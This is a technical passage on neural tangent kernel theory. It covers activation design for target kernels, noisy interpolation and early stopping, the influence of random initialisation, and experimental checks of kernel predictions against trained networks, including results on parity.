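Eleven is odd, so the target is an odd function and the kernel should be odd too. As in the earlier bound for the full parity, the best kernel gives all the odd patterns the same eigenvalue. It equals $+1$ for identical strings, $-1$ for opposite strings and 0 for all other pairs.

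Such a kernel transfers information only from a string to its opposite. For about half of the test strings, the opposite string is in the training set. Its label with the sign changed is the correct answer, and the kernel predicts it. For the other half the kernel predicts zero, and a guess is right half the time. The expected accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=75\%$. (A training set with exactly one string from every opposite pair would give 100%, but a random half contains neither string of about a quarter of the pairs.)

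The kernel of $\sin(6z)$ is close to this ideal. With inputs of length one, its value for two strings that differ in a single entry is 0.12% of its value for identical strings. Because neighbouring strings have opposite labels, even this small value would make nearly all the undecided predictions wrong at infinite width and reduce the accuracy to about 50%. At ordinary widths, the random scatter of the kernel is much larger than this value, so those predictions are close to random guesses.

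The same counting explains why ReLU does worse than chance. The bias-free network's only odd part is linear, so when it fits a training string, it gives the opposite string nearly the same value, which is wrong. These opposites make up half of the test strings. The other half come in opposite pairs, and an even function gets one of each pair right, so the total accuracy is 25%.

### Why 100% needs another explanation

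The two sine networks use the activations $10\sin(6z)$ and $\tfrac12\sin(6z)$, which differ only by a constant factor. Multiplying $\varphi$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the kernel by $\alpha^2$, which leaves the interpolant unchanged. In the kernel regime, both networks must therefore converge to the same predictions, and neither should score much above 75%. With 1,024 test strings, chance moves the score by about two percentage points, so even 82% is probably too high to come from the kernel alone.

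A larger output scale makes training lazier, by the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. The network with the factor 10 should therefore stay closer to its kernel, and its score is the closer of the two to 75%. The weights of the network with the factor $\tfrac12$ have to move much further, and Simon and colleagues did not explain that network's perfect score.

A likely reason is that a single sine neuron can compute the whole target. If $s$ is the sum of the eleven entries, their product is $-\sin(\pi s/2)$. In a network with activation $\sin(6z)$ and inputs of length one, any neuron whose weights all have absolute value 0.87 computes this function up to sign, and 0.87 is a typical size for a standard normal number. For a general neuron, the correlation with the target over all strings is, up to sign,

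$$\prod_{i=1}^{11}\sin\!\big(6w_i/\sqrt{11}\big).$$

Gradient descent can raise the product by moving every factor towards $\pm1$, where the neuron computes parity. A frozen kernel cannot describe this, since it requires that the inner weights barely move. Nobody seems to have checked whether the trained network contains such neurons.

Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, add some support. Modular addition means finding the remainder when a sum is divided by $p$, and parity is the case $p=2$. They prove that two sine neurons can represent modular addition exactly for sequences of any fixed length, whereas the width of a ReLU network must grow in proportion to the length. Their trained sine networks also generalised better than matched ReLU networks. But the input to their networks contains only the count of each symbol and omits its position,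 which makes the task easier than parity on raw strings.

Another way around this limitation is to change the distribution of the initial weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size with Gaussian initial weights does no better than guessing on the full parity after polynomially many steps of noisy gradient descent, at least under a loss that rewards correlation with the labels. With inner weights drawn from $\pm1$, the network learns the parity perfectly, even if only the output weights are trained. Training only the output weights is a fixed-kernel method, so a kernel can learn the full parity, but the reverse-engineering theorem cannot produce this kernel because it assumes Gaussian weights. With weights of $\pm1$ and suitable biases, the squared correlation between a clipped ReLU neuron and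 the parity of $d$ entries is of order $1/d$ instead of exponentially small.

### Designs since the theorem

The most direct application is by Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*. They wanted a kernel with a narrow spike at $c=1$ on top of a smooth part, so that a network could fit noisy values without disturbing the curve elsewhere. The theorem turned the spike into a small, fast ripple, and the resulting activation was approximately

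$$\text{ReLU}(z)+0.014\,\sin(100z+\pi/4).$$

A network with 20,000 hidden neurons and this activation fitted 15 noisy points on a circle and still predicted near-optimally between them, whereas one with plain ReLU did not. A low-degree polynomial would have missed the ripple, because the ripple's Hermite coefficients peak near order 10,000.

In *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2025) derive a counterpart for inputs that do not lie on a sphere, when only the output weights are trained. The designer chooses a penalty $\rho(k)$ for each frequency $k$, and the activation is the inverse Fourier transform of $1/\sqrt{\rho(k)}$. ReLU corresponds to $\rho(k)=k^4$, which for a single input is the spline penalty on $f''(x)^2$. The penalty $k^2$ gives a step function or, equally, $\log|z|$. The derivation assumes neurons spread evenly over all of space,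 which no random initialisation can achieve, so the penalty is only approximate.

Researchers studying networks that store an image or other signal as a function of its coordinates usually choose an activation first, then analyse it with the kernel. *A Unified Theory of Sinusoidal Activation Families for Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) derives the NTK for activations built from trainable sinusoids. *Spectral Gating via Damped Oscillations for Adaptive Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the kernel of a damped-oscillator activation grows with the square of the activation's amplitude, so a larger amplitude speeds up training.

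### Lengths, signs and prior knowledge

The recipe works only for inputs of the assumed length. With the activation chosen to give the kernel $c+c^2$, two perpendicular inputs of length one have a kernel value of 0, as intended. If both inputs have length two, the value is 1.5, and $K(x,x)$ rises from 2 to 21.5. Data of varying length therefore need the rescaling described earlier.

The free signs do not affect the infinite-width kernel, but they do affect how easily the network trains. In the spike construction, Haas and colleagues found that signs alternating in pairs give the bounded ripple above, while random signs give an activation that explodes at large $|z|$. Exploding gradients then make the network with random signs hard to train. The theorem does not specify which signs to choose or how wide a real network must be.

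This method also doesn't show which kernel to choose, and a poor choice can make predictions much worse. With four equally spaced samples on the circle, switching from the ReLU network with biases to a network with activation $\sin(6z)$ raises the learnability of frequency 3 from 0.03 to 0.23, but lowers that of frequency 1 from 0.94 to 0.26. The number of samples fixes the total learnability across frequencies, so treating fast and slow waves more evenly makes the sine network predict slow ones poorly.

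One can test a guess before training by checking how much of the target the kernel's leading eigenvectors contain. *Learnable Spectral Activations* (2026) does this with the training values $y$, centred to mean zero, and the orthonormal eigenvectors $q_i$ of the kernel matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue:

$$E(m)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m\langle q_i,y\rangle^2}{\|y\|^2}.$$

A kernel that suits the target has $E(m)$ close to 1 for small $m$. This measure works well for an image with thousands of sampled pixels. With five or ten samples, there are only five or ten eigenvectors and many different targets give similar values, so the choice of kernel still depends mainly on what one knew before sampling.

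## Noisy samples and when to stop training

When the training values are exact, passing through every sample does no harm. Measurements usually contain noise, so let the values be $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The kernel interpolant reproduces this noise at the samples, and the noise also affects its predictions between them. We measure the effect with the excess error, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the noiseless target $f^*$.

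### Two thirds of the noise variance

A fully trained one-hidden-layer ReLU network joins dense samples on a line with nearly straight segments. At a fraction $s$ of the way from one sample to the next, a straight segment carries the noise $(1-s)\,\varepsilon_i+s\,\varepsilon_{i+1}$. Its variance is $\sigma^2$ at the samples and $\sigma^2/2$ halfway between them, and the average over the segment is

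$$\sigma^2\int_0^1\big[(1-s)^2+s^2\big]\,ds=\tfrac23\sigma^2 .$$

The result does not depend on the number of samples or the length of the gap. For a smooth target with equally spaced samples, the error from approximating the curve with straight segments shrinks as $1/n^4$, but the noise contributes the same amount for 20 samples as for 20,000. Averaging $m$ neighbouring samples would reduce the noise variance to $\sigma^2/m$, but a straight segment averages at most two.

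The same number follows from an exact formula for the circle in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*. For $n$ equally spaced samples and a kernel with eigenvalue $\mu_k$ at frequency $k$, the noise adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2}n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{\sum_j\mu_{k+jn}^2}{\big(\sum_j\mu_{k+jn}\big)^2}.$$

For $\mu_k=1/k^2$ the ratio is $1-\tfrac23\sin^2(\pi k/n)$, which averages $\tfrac23$. The ratio is at most 1 for any kernel of this kind, so fitting the noise on equally spaced samples adds at most $\sigma^2$ to the test error. With $\mu_k=1/k^4$, which gives the cubic spline, it adds about $0.87\sigma^2$.

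### Lower bounds for fully trained networks

Lai and colleagues proved that the excess error of a fully trained wide network has a positive lower bound that depends only on $\sigma$. The bound holds with high probability under the same conditions as their linear-interpolation theorem, including equally spaced inputs and Gaussian noise. Since the network's output approaches linear interpolation of the samples, the excess error approaches $2\sigma^2/3$.

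The inconsistency paper shows that changing the kernel width does not help for translation-invariant kernels on the circle, including the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, even if the user picks the width after seeing the data. A wide kernel spreads the noise into the gaps between samples. A kernel narrower than the gaps confines the noise, but its prediction falls to zero between samples and misses the target.

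Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, cover random inputs in any fixed dimension, at the price of a weaker bound. They make four assumptions:

- The $i$-th eigenvalue is of order $i^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta>1$.
- The eigenfunctions don't reach extreme values, in a precise sense that holds whenever a single bound applies to all of them.
- The kernel is Hölder-continuous, which allows corners but no jumps.
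- The noise variance is at least $\sigma^2$ at every input.

Then, for every $\epsilon>0$ and large enough $n$, the expected excess error is at least $c\,\sigma^2n^{-\epsilon}$. The ReLU NTK on a sphere with uniform inputs satisfies the assumptions. The proof uses the fact that a ridge can only reduce the noise part of the error. With a ridge of $n\lambda$ on the diagonal, that part is about $\sigma^2\lambda^{-1/\beta}/n$. This approximation holds for $\lambda$ almost as small as $n^{-\beta}$, where the expression is nearly constant in $n$. The theorem rules out an error that falls as a power of $n$, but not one that falls more slowly, such as $1/\log n$.

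Haas and colleagues closed that gap for several kernels. They studied kernels whose norm is equivalent to a Sobolev norm of order $s$, which measures the size of a function's derivatives up to order $s$. If the target is smooth, the inputs lie in a bounded region of $d$-dimensional space, and $d/2 < s \le 3d/4$, the excess error stays above a positive constant. This holds for any prediction whose training error is below the noise level by a fixed fraction and whose kernel norm is at most a constant times the interpolant's, so stopping slightly before a perfect fit doesn't help. They extended the result to ReLU NTKs of any depth on part of a sphere of dimension two or more. A separate theorem for the whole sphere, including the circle, allows any $s>d/2$ but bounds only the average over datasets.

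### How early stopping works

In the gradient-flow solution $f_t$, training up to time $t$ fits a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of each pattern in the training values, where $\lambda$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The noise is spread evenly over all $n$ patterns, but a typical target lies mostly in the few with large eigenvalues. Training fits these first, so for a period the network has learned most of the target and little of the noise.

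Velikanov, Panov and Yarotsky (2024), in *Generalization Error of Spectral Algorithms*, use a simple approximation to the error that makes this quantitative. For a target $f^*=\sum_iv_i\phi_i$, the excess error at time $t$ is about

$$\sum_i e^{-2\lambda_it}\,v_i^2+\frac{\sigma^2}n\sum_i\big(1-e^{-\lambda_it}\big)^2 .$$

The left sum is the part of the target still missing, and the right sum is the noise fitted so far.

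On a line the ReLU NTK has $\lambda_i$ of order $1/i^2$, so by time $t$ the network has learned about $\sqrt t$ patterns, and the noise part is of order $\sigma^2\sqrt t/n$. To bound the missing part, write $v_i^2e^{-2\lambda_it}$ as $(v_i^2/\lambda_i)\cdot\lambda_ie^{-2\lambda_it}$. The second factor is at most $1/(2et)$, and the first sums to the squared kernel norm, so the missing part is at most $\|f^*\|_K^2/(2et)$. Equating $\sqrt t/n$ with $1/t$ gives

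$$t\sim n^{2/3},\qquad \text{excess error}\sim n^{-2/3}.$$

Lai and colleagues proved this rate for sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer networks, random inputs and a target of bounded kernel norm. No method has a better rate over all such targets. For 1,000 samples, $n^{2/3}$ is 100 and $n^2$ is a million, so, ignoring constants, the best time to stop is ten thousand times earlier than the time of a complete fit.

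Depth does not worsen the rate. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved optimal rates for deep ReLU networks in the kernel regime, trained by full-batch or stochastic gradient descent, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*. The required width grows only polynomially with the depth, the number of samples and the input dimension. For inputs on a circle and a target of finite kernel norm, the rate is again $n^{-2/3}$.

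### Eight noisy samples

With few samples, the constants matter more than the rates, but on the circle the whole calculation can be done exactly. This example uses eight equally spaced samples of $\sqrt2\cos\theta$, which has mean square one, with noise variance 0.25. The kernel is the one-hidden-layer NTK with biases from the earlier sections.

| Training time | Error from the target | Error from noise | Excess error |
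|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.248 | 0.031 | 0.279 |
| 3.5 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 0.0003 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Complete fit | 0.0003 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

Stopping near $t=3.5$ almost halves the error of the complete fit. By then training has fitted 92% of the frequency-1 wave but only 12% of the frequency-3 wave, which contains only noise. Stopping too early, for example at $t=1$, gives a larger error than the complete fit because half of the target is still missing. The noise part of the complete fit is $0.73\sigma^2$, already close to the limit of $\tfrac23\sigma^2$.

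In practice nobody knows the target, so the stopping time has to be chosen using the error on held-out samples. With eight samples that error estimate is very noisy, so an independent estimate of $\sigma$ helps. Training can then stop when the training error falls to roughly $\sigma^2$, since fitting any closer means fitting noise.

Researchers often stop training early in classification experiments without intending to. Lai and colleagues point out that a network can classify every training sample correctly long before its loss approaches zero. When they randomised some of the labels, they found a wider gap between the time of perfect training accuracy and the best stopping time. They suggest that many reports of harmless overfitting come from experiments with clean labels in which training ended at perfect accuracy.

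### A ridge instead of a stop

With a ridge $\delta$ added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, the regression fits a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta/n)$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$. This fraction is close to 1 when $\lambda$ is well above $\delta/n$ and close to 0 when it is well below, so the ridge acts much like stopping at time $n/\delta$. The best ridge for a target of finite kernel norm on a line therefore grows as $n^{1/3}$. The excess error also goes to zero with a fixed ridge, but the part due to noise falls only as $n^{-1/2}$.

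Early stopping fits the patterns with large eigenvalues more closely than a ridge does. It leaves a fraction $e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern unfitted, which is tiny when $\lambda$ is large, while a ridge leaves about $\delta/(n\lambda)$. In the example above, the best ridge is about 0.9 and gives an excess error of 0.115, compared with 0.101 for early stopping. For very smooth targets, early stopping also improves the rate at which the error falls with $n$. With eigenvalues of $1/i^2$, the error with a ridge falls no faster than $n^{-4/5}$ in Velikanov and colleagues' analysis, however smooth the target is, whereas early stopping can come arbitrarily close to $n^{-1}$.

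### Why the Gaussian-feature estimate gives a different number

The error estimate for random samples treats the eigenfunctions' values at the inputs as independent Gaussian numbers. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) used it in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* to derive the limiting error from interpolating noisy samples. For eigenvalues $i^{-\alpha}$, the test error including test noise tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$, so the excess error tends to $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. The ReLU NTK on a line has $\alpha=2$, so its excess error tends to $\sigma^2$ instead of $\tfrac23\sigma^2$.

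The difference comes from the independence assumption. Random placement of the samples does not explain it, because every straight segment has an average noise variance of $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ whatever its length. Any interpolant's prediction is a weighted sum $\sum_jw_j(x)\,y_j$, and noise adds $\sigma^2\sum_jw_j(x)^2$ to the expected squared error at $x$. On a line, the straight-segment fit puts all the weight on the two neighbours of $x$. These weights are positive and sum to one, so their squares sum to at most one, and this sum averages $\tfrac23$ over each segment.

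When the features are independent Gaussians, a new input is unrelated to every training input, so it has no neighbours and its weights are spread over many samples with both signs. The squares of these weights sum to $\alpha-1$ on average, which is 1 here and grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases. For $\alpha=4$ the estimate is $3\sigma^2$, but the cubic spline on equally spaced points adds only $0.87\sigma^2$. Equal spacing accounts for some of the difference, since splines can overshoot badly between unevenly spaced points. For the Gaussian kernel the estimate grows without limit, while the exact value on the circle's grid is at most $\sigma^2$.

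Mallinar and colleagues ran regressions with Gaussian features and found errors close to $\alpha\sigma^2$. The formula is therefore right under its assumption of Gaussian features, but that assumption fails for inputs on a line.

Velikanov and colleagues identified when the failure matters by comparing equally spaced samples on a circle with Gaussian features that have the same eigenvalues. With noise, the errors in the two cases agree for large $n$ unless a non-negligible share of the error comes from the smallest eigenvalues the samples can resolve. Complete interpolation is an exception because it fits all $n$ frequencies fully, and most of them have eigenvalues of that size. A well-chosen stopping time or ridge leaves those frequencies mostly unfitted. So the four-step recipe, with its ridge term, is a better guide to a regularised fit than to an interpolant, at least on a line with noisy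 data.

### Fitting the noise with narrow spikes

The lower bounds assume an ordinary kernel. Haas and colleagues constructed kernels that interpolate noisy samples in any fixed dimension and still converge to the target. They add a narrow spike of height $\rho$ to a smooth kernel $\tilde K$:

$$K(x,x')=\tilde K(x,x')+\rho\,S_\gamma(x-x'),$$

where $S_\gamma(0)=1$ and $S_\gamma$ is nearly zero beyond a distance of about $\gamma$.

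If $\gamma$ is much smaller than the distance between any two samples, the spikes contribute $\rho I$ to the kernel matrix. Away from the samples they contribute nothing to $K(x,X)$, so the prediction there is

$$f(x)=\tilde K(x,X)\,\big(\tilde K(X,X)+\rho I\big)^{-1}y .$$

This is ordinary regression with the smooth kernel and a ridge of $\rho$. At each sample, the spike adds exactly the difference between the training value and that smooth curve. In the theorem, $\rho$ tends to zero slowly enough that $n\rho^4$ grows without limit. For inputs spread over an interval, the spike width must shrink slightly faster than $n^{-2}$, because the closest two of $n$ random points are typically about $n^{-2}$ apart.

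The price is a very steep function. The noise in the straight-segment fit is a sum of triangular bumps, one at each sample, with height $\varepsilon_i$ and a half-width equal to the spacing $h$. Shrink the half-width to $\gamma$ and suppose that the rest of the curve is correct. Then

$$\text{excess error}=\frac23\,\frac\gamma h\,\sigma^2,\qquad \text{mean squared slope of the bumps}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\gamma h}.$$

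Reducing the error a hundredfold requires bumps a hundred times narrower, with slopes a hundred times steeper. Very close to a training input, a tiny change in $x$ therefore moves the prediction by the full size of the noise. The steep slopes also give the prediction a much larger norm than that of the ordinary interpolant, so the lower bound of Haas and colleagues, which covers only predictions of comparable norm, does not apply.

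The activation from the previous section, ReLU plus a fast sine ripple, produces a smooth kernel with a narrow spike where the two inputs coincide. By the closed form for sine activations, in a bias-free network with $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the small ripple adds a spike of height about 1 and angular width about 0.01 radians. The ReLU part of the kernel is also 1 for coincident inputs, so the spike acts like a ridge as large as the ReLU kernel's diagonal. The 15 training points on the circle were 0.42 radians apart on average, far more than the spike's width. After training, removing the sine term from the activation while keeping the weights left the smooth part of the fit. The ripple's amplitude and frequency needed tuning, and other choices did worse.

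So interpolation alone does not prevent a good fit. But the spiky fit predicts no better than the ridge regression it approximates, so the spikes add little if one can use a ridge penalty instead.

### When high dimension supplies the ridge

In high dimension, an ordinary kernel already contains something like a spike. Random inputs of length one in $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular when $d$ is large, with cosines of about $1/\sqrt d$. For the bias-free one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the kernel is about $0.16+0.5c$ at a small cosine $c$. Extending this line to $c=1$ gives only 0.66, but the kernel there is 1. With roughly as many samples as dimensions, the remaining 0.34 affects little besides the diagonal of the kernel matrix, so it acts as a ridge even when none is added explicitly.

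Li, Zhang and Lin survey results that make this precise when $d$ grows with $n$. Interpolation can then generalise if, for example, $n$ is proportional to $d$ and the data have low-dimensional structure. These results are consistent with the lower bounds, which fix $d$ and let $n$ grow until the samples fill the space. The built-in ridge also limits what the kernel can learn. With about $d^\ell$ samples, kernel methods fit at most a polynomial of degree $\ell$.

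Even at fixed dimension, noise does less harm when the dimension is higher. The ReLU NTK in $d$ dimensions has $\alpha=(d+1)/d$, so Mallinar and colleagues' formula gives a limiting excess error of $\sigma^2/d$. On grids in several dimensions, the constants in the noise error decay exponentially with $d$, according to the inconsistency paper. The two settings differ, and neither result gives a reliable constant for real data.

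### Deciding whether to interpolate

What matters is the noise variance relative to the error that interpolation would have without any noise. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, derived a threshold from the Gaussian-feature estimate. Let the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ and the target's squared coefficients as $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta<2\alpha+1$, and let $E_n$ be the noiseless test error with $n$ samples. For large $n$, no positive ridge improves on interpolation if and only if

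$$\frac{\sigma^2}{E_n}\le\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} .$$

If $\beta<\alpha$, the target is rougher than the kernel expects, and a ridge helps even without noise.

For a target with a kink, such as a triangle wave on a line or a crease along a surface in $d$ dimensions, $\beta=1+3/d$. The right-hand side for the ReLU NTK is then $2d/(d+1)$, which lies between 1 and 2 in every dimension. This suggests a working rule:

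1. Estimate $\sigma^2$, for instance by measuring several times at the same input.
2. Estimate the noiseless error $E_n$, from the four-step recipe or from what one knows about the target.
3. Interpolate if $\sigma^2$ is below $E_n$. Otherwise stop early or add a ridge.

The noise threshold depends on dimension and sample size through $E_n$, which falls as $n^{-3/d}$ for these targets. On a line, $E_n$ quickly becomes negligible. Straight segments through $n$ equally spaced samples of a triangle wave miss it only near the two corners, and for a wave of mean square one the average squared error is $64/(15n^3)$. With ten samples, the rule therefore allows interpolation up to a noise standard deviation of about 6.5% of the target's root mean square. With a hundred samples the limit is 0.2%, so most measured data on a line should be fitted with regularisation. In ten dimensions, going from ten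 samples to a thousand reduces $E_n$ only about fourfold, and moderate noise can remain below it for any realistic $n$. The threshold comes from an estimate that is inaccurate for interpolation on a line, so when the noise is close to it, the interpolating and regularised fits should be compared on held-out samples.

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on the image datasets MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with convolutional NTKs. Without added noise, the best ridge was close to zero on all three, and they found no sign of appreciable noise in the original labels. When they added noise to the labels, a positive ridge became optimal, and the measured errors followed the curves predicted from $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the noise level.

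## Checking the prediction against trained networks

The kernel interpolant describes an infinitely wide network that starts at zero output and trains in very small steps. No real network meets these conditions exactly, so a trained network will differ from the prediction even if the theory is correct. A good test separates the effects of the random starting function, the finite width, and changes in the kernel during training.

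### What the random start adds

Let $f_0$ be the function that the network computes before training. In the kernel regime, the error at the training inputs starts at $f_0(X)-y$ instead of $-y$, and the same integration as before gives

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-K(X,X)t/n}\big)\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

At convergence this becomes

$$f_\infty(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

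The bracket is the initial function $f_0$ minus its kernel interpolant. It is zero at every training input, so the network still fits the data. Between the training inputs, it is the part of $f_0$ that the kernel cannot reconstruct from the values of $f_0$ at those inputs.

The initial function averages to zero over random starts, and so does the bracket. The kernel interpolant is therefore the mean prediction of many wide networks, not the prediction of any one of them. The spread around the mean depends on the NNGP kernel $\Sigma$, the covariance of $f_0$. With $w=K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x)$, the variance at $x$ is

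$$\Sigma(x,x)-2\,w^\top\Sigma(X,x)+w^\top\Sigma(X,X)\,w .$$

For the three samples $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and the network of Lai and colleagues, the mean prediction at $x=0.5$ is 0.569, with a standard deviation of 0.113. At $x=2$, outside the data, the mean is $-0.672$ and the standard deviation is 0.52. Training only the output layer would change the mean at $x=0.5$ to 0.649. This difference of 0.08 is smaller than the standard deviation, so we cannot tell from a single trained network which of the two kernels is right. The average of 30 networks has a standard error of 0.021, which is small enough to distinguish them.

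Suppose a three-layer ReLU network trained once on five points shows a small bump on either side of zero, where straight segments were expected. The network's initial function can easily produce such bumps, because its contribution to the trained network is zero at the samples but can rise or fall between them. Retraining from a new random seed tests this explanation, since bumps from the initial function will change shape or sign, while bumps from the kernel will reappear.

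If we check a bump by treating the NTK as the covariance of a random function and computing how likely each value is given the data, we get the right mean but the wrong standard deviation. At $x=0.5$ in the three-point example, the standard deviation would be 0.431, almost four times the true one. The most likely value must still equal the interpolant, so if the likelihood peaks elsewhere, the code has a bug or the matrix inversion has lost precision.

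### Removing the initial function

The twin-neuron start described earlier makes $f_0$ exactly zero. Simon and colleagues instead subtracted $f_0$ from the network's output, which works for any architecture and needs only a stored copy of the initial parameters.

The network's initial output $f_0$ has to be subtracted during training. Subtracting it only at the end gives $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}(y-f_0(X))$, which misses the training values by $f_0(X)$.

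Setting the output weights $a_r$ to zero also gives $f_0=0$, but it changes the kernel. The derivatives with respect to the inner weights are proportional to $a_r$, so the hidden layer's contribution disappears and only the output-layer kernel remains. The network then fits a smooth, spline-like curve instead of nearly straight segments, which makes a correct formula for the full NTK appear to fail.

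### A test protocol

1. Compute the kernel for the exact network in the code, with the same layers, biases, weight variances, parameterisation and input scale. Check that the learning rates of the layers match the ones the kernel assumes.
2. Train with small steps until the training error is negligible, or stop at a time $t$ and compare with $f_t$ instead of $f_\infty$.
3. Remove the initial function and repeat the run with at least ten seeds.
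4. Repeat everything at several widths, each four times the one before.
5. Record the network's own kernel before training, $K_0$, and after training, $K_T$, on a grid that includes points between the samples.
6. On the same grid, plot the infinite-width interpolant, the interpolant computed from $K_0$, and the trained network.

The gap between the two interpolants comes from the randomness of a finite network's kernel. If the steps are small and training has converged, the gap between the $K_0$ interpolant and the trained network comes from the kernel changing during training. Both gaps should shrink as the width grows, and the one due to randomness roughly halves each time the width quadruples. If the total gap stops shrinking, the calculation probably uses the wrong kernel or omits a correction. In Jin and Montúfar's experiments, the unadjusted straight line caused such a plateau.

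A simple measure of kernel movement is $\|K_T-K_0\|/\|K_0\|$, with the norm taken over all pairs of grid points. Rescaling $K_T$ first to match $K_0$ as closely as possible helps, because growth by a common factor speeds up training but doesn't change the interpolant.

Test error alone is a weak check because different curves can have the same error. If the true value at $x=0.5$ were 0.609, the predictions from the full NTK and the output-layer kernel would both be off by 0.04, in opposite directions. Comparing the curves themselves would show the difference.

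### How narrow a network can be

Simon and colleagues' main experiments used networks of width 500. They also trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers at widths down to 20 to see how far the predictions extend. The targets were four parity functions on eight-bit strings. The researchers report good agreement even for narrow networks in the main text, but in the appendix they say only that the predictions stay informative down to width 50. At every width, the networks learned the simpler parities better, as the kernel predicts.

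Even a network of width 50 has 8,151 parameters, and there are only 256 eight-bit strings. The experiment therefore supports using the theory for narrow networks that still have many more parameters than samples.

They also tested something closer to the shape of the curve, the average squared slope of the prediction. On the circle, their estimates of the mean and variance of each coefficient give

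$$\mathbb E\big[\hat f'(\theta)^2\big]=\sum_i k_i^2\,\mathcal L_i^2\Big(v_i^2+\frac{\mathcal E}{n}\Big),$$

where $k_i$ is the frequency of eigenfunction $i$, $\mathcal L_i$ its learnability, $v_i$ its coefficient in the target, and $\mathcal E$ the expected squared error. The formula matched both kernel regression and trained finite networks on a circle of 256 points. The squared slope gives most weight to high frequencies, which contribute little to the test error, so this is a more demanding check than the error itself.

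### Finite samples and finite width on the circle

The 2026 thesis by Kalvankar separates the effects of sampling, width and kernel movement for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on the circle. The sampling result needs care when there are few samples. In place of the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, the average strength with which a random sample of $n$ points acts on a wave of frequency $k$ is

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\lambda_k+\frac{K(0)}n .$$

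The extra term comes from pairing each sample with itself. In Kalvankar's scaling, $K(0)=1.5$ and $\lambda_3=0.011$. With eight samples, the strength at frequency 3 is about 0.20, and nearly all of it comes from the extra term. The two terms are equal at around 130 samples. Kalvankar calls the extra term small once there are a few hundred samples, which is true for the lowest frequencies but optimistic for frequency 3. The experiments on how fast each wave decays used 4,096 samples, which makes the extra term about 3% of $\lambda_3$.

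This error is in the Fourier description of training, not in the interpolant, which uses the kernel matrix of the actual samples and so needs no correction, however few samples there are.

Kalvankar compared the finite-width kernel at initialisation with its infinite-width limit, using 100 random starts at each width. At low frequencies, the differences fell steadily as the width grew and stayed far below the theoretical bound. Higher frequencies needed wider networks before the kernel's eigenvectors lined up with sines and cosines. A rough calculation suggests this is because the random terms that mix neighbouring frequencies are of order $1/(k^2\sqrt m)$, while the eigenvalues of those frequencies differ by only about $1/k^3$, so the mixing grows like $k/\sqrt m$.

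At widths of 128 and 256, where the kernel changed most during training, letting it change gave a lower loss than freezing it. The advantage was small at 512, and at 1,024 the frozen kernel did better. The loss was computed over the entire circle, so these runs compare how quickly the networks fit a known function, not how well they predict between a few samples.

Most of the gain in low frequencies was in the constant and frequency 1. Low frequencies also gained strength when Kalvankar gave all the waves in the target equal amplitudes, and when the fast waves had the largest amplitudes. A possible reason is that the input to each neuron is $\|w\|\cos(\theta-\psi)+b$, where $\psi$ is the direction of the neuron's weight vector. This input contains only a constant and a wave of frequency 1, and faster waves appear only after the ReLU. Training on a target without either component would test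 this explanation, but nobody has reported doing so.

### Smooth targets and products of a few bits

Ganguli and Constantinescu looked for targets on which networks and kernels perform differently. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the kernel changing during training, because the kernel comes from a network of depth four and the trained network has two layers. They also trained with Adam, which adapts the step size of each parameter, and with weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. The results show which method predicts better, but not whether a given network's predictions match those of its own kernel.

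On smooth targets, neither method was consistently more accurate. For waves of frequency 1 to 5 on the circle, the gap between kernel and network did not grow with frequency. With 50 samples of the lowest-frequency wave, the network's error was $2.5\times10^{-6}$ and the kernel's was $3.4\times10^{-5}$. With 5,000 samples, the kernel had the lower error, around $10^{-11}$ compared with $10^{-7}$ for the network. All of these errors are negligible for most purposes.

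The difference was very large on products of a few bits. Each input is a string of 30 or 50 entries, each $\pm1$, and the target is the product of three or four of them. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1.

| Target | Samples | Products of that size | Kernel error | Network error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 bits | 2,000 | 4,060 | 0.95 | 0.0050 |
| 3 of 30 bits | 5,000 | 4,060 | 0.76 | 0.00005 |
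| 4 of 30 bits | 5,000 | 27,405 | 1.07 | 0.00028 |
| 4 of 30 bits | 10,000 | 27,405 | 1.01 | 0.0000003 |
| 3 of 50 bits | 5,000 | 19,600 | 1.02 | 0.0056 |
| 4 of 50 bits | 5,000 | 230,300 | 1.09 | 0.068 |

The conservation law explains the kernel's failure. A fully connected network's kernel does not change when we reorder the bits, so all 27,405 products of four bits have the same expected learnability. Total learnability over all patterns is at most 10,000, so each of these products has at most 0.365, and the squared error is at least $(1-0.365)^2=0.40$. Simpler and more complex products also count towards the total, so the error is higher still. The bound holds for fully connected kernels of any depth, so the mismatch in depth does not affect this explanation.

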